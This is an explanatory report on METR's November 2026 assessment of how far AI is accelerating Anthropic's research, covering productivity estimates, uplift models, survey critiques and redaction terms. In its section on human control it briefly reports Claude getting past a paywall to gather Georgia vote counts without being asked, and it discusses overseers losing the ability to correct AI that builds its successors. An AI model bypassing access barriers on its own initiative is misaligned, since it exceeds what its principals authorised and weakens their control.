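# METR's November 2026 findings on human control and early signs of recursive self-improvement at Anthropic

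## What it would mean for AI to build its own successor

On 5 November 2026 the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how much artificial intelligence (AI) is speeding up AI research and development at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and judged that AI probably accounted for most of the speedup. It also concluded that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting this might soon change.

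METR, based in Berkeley, California, tests what advanced AI systems can do and what risks they pose. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it studies, though they give it free access to their models. METR has run trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic.

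Anthropic sells Claude to the public and to businesses, and its staff use Claude to develop the next version. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole AI industry to improve its models more slowly. By then METR had been working at the company for several weeks.

### The stages of making a model

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) divides the making of a leading model into engineering and research. Engineering covers the code, the machines and the supervision of training. Research covers deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. The two are hard to separate in practice, so the process is easier to understand by following a single change into a finished model.

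Work on a new model starts when someone suspects, for example, that it would learn more from cleaner data or that a different internal design would make better use of the same computing power. A laboratory has more ideas than it can test, so a person has to decide which ones deserve time and machines, usually with little evidence. Researchers then try the change on small models, because a full-sized run is too expensive to use on an untested idea. They decide what to compare, how big a difference counts as real, and whether an effect in a small model will hold in a large one. Every step needs code, and the person's part in writing it is to specify what the program must do and to accept or reject the result.

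Pretraining is the long training run in which a new model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous amount of writing and other data. People choose the size of the model, the mix of data and the amount of computing power beforehand. During the run, they mostly monitor it and, if something breaks, decide whether to continue or return to an earlier saved copy. Mistakes at this stage are expensive because repeating the run costs so much.

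Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a program, another model or a person. People choose the tasks and decide what earns a high score, which determines much of how the finished model behaves. Evaluation then tests the model for ability and danger. People choose the tests, judge how far to trust the scores, and decide whether to release the model. What they learn gives them ideas for the next model.

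AI is better at some steps in this chain than at others because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answers. It has brought fast gains in coding and mathematics, but it is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, gives choosing a new research direction as an example. Anthropic described the same pattern in its own work, where Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but fell well short of them at choosing goals.

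### Four ways to divide the work

In the mildest arrangement, AI assists people. Anthropic's staff worked this way in the early chatbot years, starting in 2023, when they asked for snippets of code and pasted them into their own files. They made every decision and did most of the work.

Once AI does most of the execution, people's role narrows to choosing the work and checking the results. In one case Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude the goal, access to the machines and little more than some text about the problem. Claude worked out the method itself, testing one setting after another until it found the obscure debugging option responsible. It then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix, all in about two hours. Anthropic estimated that the same work would take a person two to three days.

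At a later stage, AI makes important contributions unaided, such as finding and establishing a real improvement to how models are made. METR's threshold, as worded, falls here, and it covers only contributions that are autonomous, highly significant, and related to the most important parts of training. A small repair that AI makes alone is not highly significant, a large improvement that it reaches under a researcher's guidance is not autonomous, and an impressive solo result on a side question is not about the most important parts of training.

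In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, AI came close to that line but did not cross it. Teams of Claude agents (copies of the model that act on their own over many steps) worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97%, in 800 cumulative hours of work and with roughly $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and AI does best on problems that come with a ready-made score. The result also did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

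In the most extreme case, AI would run the whole development cycle: it would choose the ideas, run the experiments, train and evaluate the new model, and hand the work to that model, which would do the same again. Anthropic expects that people would then mostly oversee and verify the work, and that the supply of computing power and the speed at which AI finds more efficient methods would determine the pace.

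A laboratory can be at different points on this scale for different kinds of work. It can hand nearly all of its coding to AI while people still make every decision about pretraining. Forecasters also expect a gap between the later steps. Benjamin Todd, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by the middle of 2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year.

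### What counts as recursive self-improvement

Anthropic reserves the term recursive self-improvement for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor "fully autonomously". Favaro and Clark wrote in June that Anthropic had not reached this point, that it was not inevitable, and that it could arrive sooner than most institutions were ready for. They thought the company was more likely heading toward a world where AI does most of the development while people still set directions and judge results. Nothing METR published in November contradicts this. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a close summary of the assessment, notes that METR does not describe AI as improving itself without human involvement.

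Others, including Anthropic's chief executive, use the term for much less. In his September essay, which Chan and Huamani quote, Amodei defined recursive self-improvement as "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI". Under that definition it is a matter of degree, and an engineer who hands Claude a broken training job is already taking part in it. Amodei could therefore describe it as the main driver of recent progress three months after his company had said that it had not yet reached it. The two statements are compatible because they use different definitions.

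Economists tend to focus on the feedback from AI's help with AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 note for METR by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, discusses whether that help could grow strong enough to keep progress accelerating by itself. This is a separate question from whether a person still chooses the experiments. Headlines are even less precise, as when Scripps News ran a September story about disclosures from two laboratories under the title *AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, 2026). The summary below that headline made the milder claim that AI was "increasingly" building its next version.

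Anthropic's strict definition also leaves out speed. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates the claim that AI will soon automate AI research completely from the claim that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He takes METR's findings as strong evidence for the first claim and only moderate evidence for the second. A system could build its successor without human help and still do it slowly, if each improvement were harder to find than the last.

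### Why research can speed up while people still choose

Acceleration is the current rate of progress in what models can do, divided by an earlier rate. Automation is the extent to which AI does work that people used to do. A doubled pace of progress therefore doesn't mean that automation is half complete.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, shows why. When one part of a process speeds up, the remaining parts limit the overall gain. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher spends 90% of the week writing code and running experiments and 10% deciding what to try and what the results mean. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the researcher gets a little over five times as much done. If AI makes it instantaneous, the researcher gets ten times as much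 done. In both cases, the researcher still makes every decision they made before.

Five times the output per researcher would give less than five times the progress, however, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and AI help does not create more of it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) makes this point at length; Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In her simplest model, labour and experimental computing power matter equally, and the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so five times the labour gives about 2.2 times the discoveries. Overall progress rises by less than that, because part of it comes from using more computing power in training. If AI took over most of the execution and people kept all the judgement, the company as a whole might therefore progress roughly twice as fast.

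Faster execution also changes which experiments people choose to run. One Anthropic researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments when coding a single idea took a day or two, and that with AI they now test many more ideas. Brinsa (2026) repeats the remark in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* but cautions that an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run, and that ten quick experiments may produce nothing worth keeping.

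A company can also accelerate without automating anything, for example by buying more chips. And it can automate a task but gain little speed if that task wasn't the bottleneck. Anthropic ran into a version of this when Claude began producing code faster than people could review it, and review became the new bottleneck.

How much the remaining human share matters is disputed. One objection is that choosing the right problem is the valuable part of research, so AI without this skill is only a capable assistant. Anthropic answers that breakthroughs are rare and most progress is incremental. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. AI is already good at that. This is a persuasive argument that AI can speed up research, but a much weaker one that AI could do without people. For that, Favaro and Clark rely on early evidence, which they call narrow, that Claude's research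 judgement is improving.

The distinction matters because someone watching for danger who waits for full automation could miss years' worth of progress arriving in months. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

### Two senses of human control

"Human control" can mean that people direct the research by choosing the problems, judging the results and deciding what goes into the next model. It can also mean that people can stop or correct an AI system that does something they do not want. METR's November finding is mainly about who directs the research, and it is weak evidence on whether Anthropic could stop or correct a model that worked against it. In its November progress report, METR (2025) announced a separate line of work to assess the risk of losing control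 of the most advanced systems across the industry.

People can have one kind of control without the other. During an internal statistics project at Anthropic, Claude got past a paywall to collect vote counts from the state of Georgia, a case Bot Mutiny also lists. People had set the project, but nobody had asked Claude to get past the paywall. In the opposite case, AI might run an entire research programme inside a system that people can inspect, pause and roll back.

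Still, people who stop directing the work will probably find it harder to correct problems. They are less likely to notice that something is wrong if they no longer choose the experiments or read the code. Anthropic warns that the rare faults in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood. People can begin to lose understanding while they are still nominally in charge. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks for no apparent reason and they realize "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

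## November 2025 to October 2026: what Anthropic reported about its own research

Before METR's assessment, most of what outsiders knew about the pace of Anthropic's research came from Anthropic. The company released the information in pieces from November 2025, mostly in system cards, the long reports on abilities and risks that it publishes with each new model. Staff members' median estimate of how much AI raised their output rose from a doubling in November to a quadrupling in March, although the two surveys used different questions and respondents. Outsiders doubted that staff estimates and counts of code could show how much AI was helping, though few doubted that it helped.

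### A doubling among heavy users

Anthropic's published Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards different AI capabilities require. When the company released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the policy included a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would reach roughly when it could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Automated tests were becoming less able to rule this out. On a suite of tasks resembling its researchers' own projects, Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would show a model was under the threshold, and Opus 4.5 scored 0.604. The model did fall short on a harder programming test, writing a compiler for an unusual new language. It passed 93.7% of the basic checks but only 69.37% of the complex ones, where it needed 90%.

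Anthropic also asked its staff how Opus 4.5 affected their work, reasoning that watching AI's effect inside the company might cost less and work better than a fully representative set of test tasks. It recruited 18 technical employees, mostly from the 30 heaviest internal users of Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run code on a user's machine. Each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks, kept notes, and then estimated how much more productive it made them. The median estimate was a gain of 100%, or twice the output, and the mean was 220%, so a few people must have given very high figures. Two participants described the model as nearly a full replacement for an entry-level researcher, with serious caveats, but none of the 18 thought it had crossed the threshold.

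The participants were enthusiasts, so the median is a poor guide to the company as a whole. Most would rather have given up Opus 4.5 than Claude Code, and Anthropic concluded that the tool contributed more to the gain than the model did. Participants found Opus 4.5 excellent on well-specified tasks but said it lacked a human colleague's grasp of what the work was for.

### The February risk report and METR's review

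In February 2026 Anthropic published a Risk Report, its periodic public account of the dangers from its models. In one section, the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6, the successor to Opus 4.5, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It reasoned that AI research is the field it understands best, and so can serve as an early warning for the others. It said Opus 4.6 could not replace even entry-level AI researchers, and concluded that the risk from automated research in general was low. By then most of the company's tests of autonomous work were too easy for Opus 4.6, and Anthropic based its claim about entry-level researchers mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

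METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, directed most of its criticism at that survey. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 45% would all have answered "unlikely", even though 45% is not a very low risk. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

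METR also thought the wording might have nudged people toward reassuring answers. Staff were told at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs to deciding whether the model had reached a higher danger level, and the key table covered capabilities that "we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 still gave a more worrying answer than "unlikely" at first. Anthropic messaged those five to clarify what they had meant, but not those whose answers implied low risk. It reported that the five had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, though it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

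One of the five never gave a direct answer. Anthropic nonetheless wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, which, as METR pointed out, counted a missing response as a "no". In fact, 15 of the 16 participants put the chance below 50%, some of them only after the follow-up, and one did not say. METR listed this as a significant problem in its original review, then dropped it from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. The missing answer mattered because the Risk Report used the survey to show that nobody disagreed, though one answer would hardly have changed the overall picture.

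METR still accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, but on other grounds. It had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's published evidence alone. It was also uncertain whether ruling out full automation was enough to make the risk low, because progress could speed up greatly before then. It recommended that Anthropic track quantities such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on research inputs, which would show a change in pace earlier than a poll would.

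The terms of the review favoured Anthropic, which could have vetoed publication altogether. METR said it wanted to move away from this arrangement. Anthropic did not block or remove anything.

### Mythos Preview and the fourfold estimate

While METR was finishing that review, Anthropic announced a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, though its staff had been using it since at least March. Anthropic's internal capability index had begun to climb faster with this model, which raised the question of whether AI had caused the acceleration.

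Anthropic wrote in the system card that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". It had interviewed the people responsible, who confirmed that they had made the advances without significant help from the weaker models available at the time. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was least able to substantiate in public, because the details of the advance were sensitive research information. It gave outside reviewers more detail. Everyone else had to rely on Anthropic's account of what the researchers recalled. People who overestimate AI's help in a productivity poll might also underestimate it when asked who made a discovery.

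As a fallback, the card argued that even if AI had caused the jump, an earlier model would have been responsible, not Mythos Preview, the model under assessment. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, called this reasoning backward, because if weaker models had already sped up the research a good deal, a stronger one should speed it up more. The essay did not treat the flaw as a major one.

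The same system card reported that technical staff estimated Mythos Preview had raised their productivity about fourfold compared with having no AI. Anthropic later explained that the figure came from an informal poll on Slack, the company's chat system. The 130 people who chose to take part picked from fixed options, and the question mentioned a gain of 1.25 times as an example, which may have influenced their answers. Anthropic wrote in June that it expected the true figure for March to be "somewhat lower" but found the general claim plausible.

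Redwood Research's main difficulty was that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what "four times" meant. The most literal reading is that, without AI, every employee would have to work four times as fast, in meetings and in thought as well as in code, for Anthropic to be as well off as it is now. This is researcher uplift in the strict sense. A weaker claim is that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI. That could easily be true of someone who spent the week on tasks they took on only because AI made them quick. A third possibility is that AI is worth as much as having four times the staff, which is less than having the same staff work four times as fast, because more people get in each other's way. And if AI writes 90% of the code, it doesn't follow that anyone is ten times as productive.

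Redwood Research thought the literal reading very unlikely. It guessed, with low confidence, that the uplift was about 1.55 times, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. It believed that Anthropic employees who had thought about the question in detail would also put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. Learning that a fourfold uplift was real would have shortened its median forecast for AI that fully automates coding from four years away to about 1.3. Because it thought such an uplift would be so important, it objected to Anthropic publishing the number with almost no information about the survey.

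Anthropic had argued that even a fourfold gain in productivity would make overall progress less than twice as fast, because research also needs computing power. Redwood Research agreed. It modelled the rate of algorithmic research as researcher uplift (the gain in productivity) to the power 0.55, multiplied by experimental computing power to the power 0.45. With computing power held fixed, a fourfold uplift gives 4^0.55, or about 2.15 times the research. Redwood estimated that algorithmic research accounts for only about two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast (2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3). Redwood's own guess was an uplift of 1.55, which by the same formula would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

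Anthropic and Redwood Research disagreed about how much uplift it would take to double the pace of overall progress. Anthropic estimated around 40 times, roughly ten times the uplift it was seeing, while Redwood Research's formula gives 5.3 times. To produce Anthropic's figure, the formula's exponent on labour would have to be about 0.25 instead of 0.55, meaning extra research labour would be worth far less without extra chips. Redwood Research considered anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and across that range a fourfold uplift speeds up overall progress by about 1.3 to 2.1 times. Anthropic had not published the model behind its estimate. The difference matters because Anthropic treated a doubling as the mark of dramatic acceleration, and a literal reading of its own poll could put it either close to that mark or far from it, depending on which estimate is used.

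### What the June measurements tested

*When AI builds itself*, the essay that Anthropic published in June, relied less on opinion. Anthropic reported that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged, or accepted into the shared base that its systems run on. The share had been in the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Company leaders had publicly said 90% or more, but they were including scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is conservative, since Anthropic cannot trace every line to its author and some of the rest came from automatic tools. People at Anthropic were typing very little of the code by then, but they still decided what most of it was for and reviewed the result.

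Engineers were also merging far more code. The amount per person was steady from 2021 through 2024, began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and by the second quarter of 2026 was eight times the earlier level. Anthropic conceded that this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity because it measures quantity, not quality. Some of the extra code did work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. No manager would have assigned someone to it for that long, so the estimate is little evidence of how much faster Anthropic's main research was moving.

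Anthropic also measured how often Claude Code finished a job without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer could not say in advance what a solution would look like, the success rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. This is closer to a measure of judgement than a count of lines of code, because Claude had to find its own method. But a person had picked the problem, so it covers only judgement about how to solve one. A copy of Claude also did the grading, and the mix of tasks changes over time as staff learn what they can safely hand over. Those weaknesses alone cannot explain a 50-point rise, but they make the exact figure less reliable than the direction of the change.

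The speed test is the essay's cleanest and narrowest measurement. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

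Anthropic warned readers not to treat the 52-fold result as a speedup of real training, because it depends on how inefficient the starting code is. Code that engineers have already tuned would leave less room for improvement. The comparison between models is still sound because the starting code and rules stayed the same. Working in a loop with a fixed goal and automatic scoring, Claude went from roughly human level to far beyond it in under a year. The test could not show whether Claude would have recognized that this code was worth speeding up.

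Only one of the measurements dealt directly with research judgement. Anthropic searched its researchers' Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 for moments when the researcher had taken a wrong approach and later corrected it, and found 129. It then gave various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked each what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step. Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

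Anthropic said that the 64% win rate does not mean Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The company had picked moments when the person was known to have chosen badly. When it ran the same test on 127 moments when the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. This lower rate is reassuring because it shows that the judge did not always favour the models. Anthropic did not report how often its researchers choose badly, so the two rates cannot be combined into an overall score. The rise from 51% to 64% does suggest that Claude was getting better at noticing when an investigation was unproductive. But it was only choosing the next step in a project that someone else had started, which is a smaller decision than what a laboratory should work on for the next six months.

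### From lines of code to research output

Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate how much researcher uplift the eightfold rise in code implied. He labelled his note as his own opinion because some of his colleagues disagreed with it.

Kwa's simplest model treats a researcher's output as the product of two inputs, code and everything else (thinking, writing, talking to colleagues), each raised to a power equal to its share of the working week before AI. Kwa assumed that coding used to take half the week. If AI multiplies the amount of code by 8 and doesn't change the other input, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83. More generally, if coding took a share β of the week and AI multiplies the amount of code by M, the uplift is M^β.

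One objection is that more code cannot make up for a shortage of ideas. If every research finding needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of thought, and coding took half the week before AI, then by Amdahl's law AI could at most double the rate of findings, even if it made coding instantaneous.

Kwa replied that in such a world Anthropic would not be producing eight times as much code, because a researcher with twice as many findings needs only twice as much code and would waste time writing more. He then asked what else would have to be true for an eightfold rise to make sense. The answer depends on how easily code can replace other work, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, neither can replace the other, and higher values mean easier replacement. The simple calculation above corresponds to a value of 1.

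| Elasticity of substitution | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift in the last column barely changes from row to row. If code is a poor substitute for thought, people must have cut back on coding, so AI must have sped up coding enormously for them to produce eight times as much code. That leaves them much more time for thinking. If code is a good substitute, people spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller speedup explains the same output. Kwa found the top row implausible because he doubted that Anthropic's researchers spent only 3.5% of their time coding. When he refined the estimate by letting AI speed up routine code more than critical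 code, the uplift fell to between 2.33 and 2.66. His central guess was about 2.5.

The calculation depends on two assumptions that the data do not test. The first is that a line of code in 2026 does as much as a line did in 2024. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Claude's code is 1.83 times as wordy, which Kwa called a "sketchy" central estimate, the eightfold rise shrinks to about 4.4 and the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08. He doubted that wordiness could account for much more than a factor of two. Claude was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level. Output then rose to 5.8 and then 8 times the old level over the next two quarters.

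The other assumption is that people write code only when it is the best use of their time for research. Kwa's reply to the bottleneck objection depends mostly on this assumption, which is the weaker of the two. Programming with an AI agent is fun and makes it easy to build things that are nice to have but hardly matter. Kwa's own examples from METR include a tool for visualising how a project's tasks depend on one another. Anthropic is also a software business, so some of its new code goes into products and does not advance its research. If much of the extra code is of these kinds, the company could merge eight times as much code as before even if thinking were still a hard limit on research. Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR who commented on a draft, thought that wordiness and low-value code together might reduce the real increase to about 2.5 times, which by Kwa's formula would mean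 an uplift of only 1.6.

Kwa's estimate is still consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that its AI-driven speedup was "well short of" a doubling, because Anthropic was describing the pace of overall progress and Kwa the output of researchers. Under Redwood Research's formula, an uplift of 2.5 makes overall progress about 1.4 times as fast. Kwa was estimating the uplift from code alone, so any help Claude gave with the rest of the researchers' work would add to it.

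### Why researchers distrust self-reports

The trial that supplied the figures on wordiness also measured how AI affected developers' speed. METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly assigned which of their tasks they could use AI for. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. They were using the tools of early 2025, and part of the slowdown came from inexperience with them, so the trial doesn't show how useful Claude was at Anthropic a year later. The finding that still matters is that skilled people misjudged the effect of AI on their own work by about 40 percentage points without noticing. Kwa reported that when METR later tried to measure the effect again, developers so disliked working without AI that a randomised trial was no longer feasible.

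Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics, and founders, separate from the big AI labs' own polls. It asked how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and how much more useful work people were producing with it (value). The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording. The two differ because people use AI for things that were not worth doing before. For example, a researcher might get an interactive dashboard in ten minutes instead of two days, which saves a lot of time but adds little value because the project hardly needed it.

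METR suspected that Anthropic's staff had answered the question about speed. If the same gap between speed and value held at Anthropic, a fourfold answer would correspond to 1.9 to 2.7 times the value, which is close to Kwa's range. This conversion is rough, and it may lower the figure too much because Anthropic's poll asked people to consider only the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway.

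METR also questioned its own respondents' estimates. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates in the survey. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the 2025 trial, or they may have overcorrected for it. The sample was also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI.

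METR advised companies that want to track their own acceleration to ask about value instead of speed, and to ask managers or productivity specialists before asking the people doing the work. The answers would still be opinions rather than measurements, but a manager can at least compare what a team delivered this quarter with what it delivered a year ago. That is easier than imagining your own week without Claude.

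### The position in September

Anthropic made its last public statement on the subject before METR's report when it released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the new model was as good as or slightly better than Claude Mythos 5.1 at AI research, the company's internal measures did not show a "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration", and Opus 5.5 was far from able to substitute for its research scientists and engineers.

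This sets an upper limit on the speedup but doesn't give its actual size. It is consistent with progress 1.8 times as fast, a doubling that came partly from extra computing power, or a doubling too recent to count as sustained. In an August risk report, Anthropic had also judged the risks from its July models to be low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that conclusion but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

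Anthropic added that outside testing of Opus 5.5 was consistent with its own findings. METR (2026) did some of that testing, unpaid, with ten business days of access to the model. It set out to assess whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR stressed that it was not checking Anthropic's compliance with any particular threshold, and Anthropic had the chance to edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. Tests of a model's abilities can partly show whether Opus 5.5 would accelerate research, but determining whether Anthropic's research had already sped up requires the company's own records and access to its staff.

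## August to October 2026: what METR was allowed to see and to publish

METR gained access to those records and to the staff on 12 August 2026. It worked at Anthropic until 29 October and published a week later. Bot Mutiny puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people for a little over eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work. That is a small team for a question on which Anthropic's own researchers disagreed. METR described its access to the company's data as "unprecedented", but it had much less freedom over what it could publish.

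### Company records and fifteen interviews

METR's list of what it received, quoted by Mowshowitz, includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for each, benchmark scores for internal models, and Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work. Anthropic also shared forecasts of how a future model would perform. Bot Mutiny adds figures on headcount and on how much employees used AI.

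The scores of unreleased models fill a gap in the public record, because a model can be in use inside a laboratory for months before customers see it, and some models never go on sale. METR therefore used the date on which a model became available to most of Anthropic's employees, which, as Brinsa points out, puts unreleased models on the same timeline as the others. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule out a claim that the public releases alone would allow, that Claude's abilities jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise improved at the old pace.

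Headcount and computing power also matter because estimating AI's share of a speedup requires knowing how fast these other inputs grew. Outsiders usually have to guess at these numbers.

METR also held about fifteen interviews with staff, too few to represent the whole company. But interviewers can ask everyone to explain their answers, which Anthropic had not done in its February survey.

METR read both the public and private versions of the August Risk Report for its companion review. The two differed in detail and tone. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less sure in the private version that its speedup was still below a factor of two.

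Anthropic could decline individual requests, although Brinsa reports that the access still exceeded METR's expectations. METR worked from records and interviews. It neither asked for nor received the chance to run the unreleased models itself, so it had to rely on the scores Anthropic had recorded for them. If Anthropic had run a benchmark carelessly, METR would have had to find the error in the records. This part of the assessment is still valuable as an independent analysis of Anthropic's own measurements.

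Anthropic widened METR's access in the autumn. In September Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and on 15 October, two weeks before the assessment ended, the company announced that it had started to do so with a team from METR. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it aimed to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company understands. Six METR employees received company equipment, a place to work and the use of internal tools, EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic could still require some redactions.

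### What Anthropic could remove

Under the terms of the assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's text, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. The same terms covered the companion review. METR's right to disclose matters because without it, Anthropic could have removed evidence and left a report that looked complete.

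Anthropic had removed nothing from METR's May review, but this time it used its right to redact. METR wrote that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's highest-level conclusions about risk, though METR could share the conclusions freely. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and described other redactions where they occurred. Some of the missing items were difficult to describe because a clear description would have revealed what Anthropic wanted to protect.

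Most of the evidence METR was allowed to publish is about speed. It includes METR's analysis of Anthropic's internal capability index, with how much the result changes under different assumptions. METR could also report informal Slack polls in which staff estimated their own speedup by clicking on emoji, though it treated these as very loose evidence. It could publish some interview remarks too, including one researcher's view that hiring was probably the biggest cause of the faster pace.

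Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks that might stop progress from accelerating further. Brinsa adds that outsiders cannot see some of the evidence METR used to decide whether AI or something else explained the speedup. A trend in test scores can show that models are improving faster, but not why or whether the pace will keep rising, so readers depend much more heavily on METR's word for those questions.

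Readers can still check whether METR chose a sensible starting date for the faster period, whether the earlier period was unusually slow, and how much the answer changes if the harder benchmark tasks count for more. METR's alternative analyses help with this. Readers cannot run the unreleased models, question the people METR interviewed, or judge whether the redacted evidence would persuade them. People outside Anthropic can repeat very little of METR's assessment. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said of the October arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to a TechCrunch report picked up by EconoTimes.

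METR called the evidence missing from its public case more informative, but wrote that much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both quite uncertain about how to put it together. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that it has a stronger case than the one it could publish. He may be right, but the unpublished evidence might not support estimates higher than the published ones, even if it is more informative. METR conceded that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

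### Money, friendships and permission

METR's independence matters because readers must rely on its judgement. Anthropic did not pay for the assessment, but it did supply free tokens, the units of text by which AI companies measure the use of their models. Bot Mutiny reports that METR used most of them for data analysis, so Claude presumably did some of the analysis of how much Claude speeds up research.

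METR uses the access and tokens it gets from AI companies for research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so it benefits beyond this one project. These resources have some value to a nonprofit, but they tie METR to the companies much less than a fee would.

Personal ties may matter more. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI lab staff. Gyges (2026) praised this candour in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* but thought the disclosure understated the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have a conflict of interest, and Gyges argued that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the same rules.

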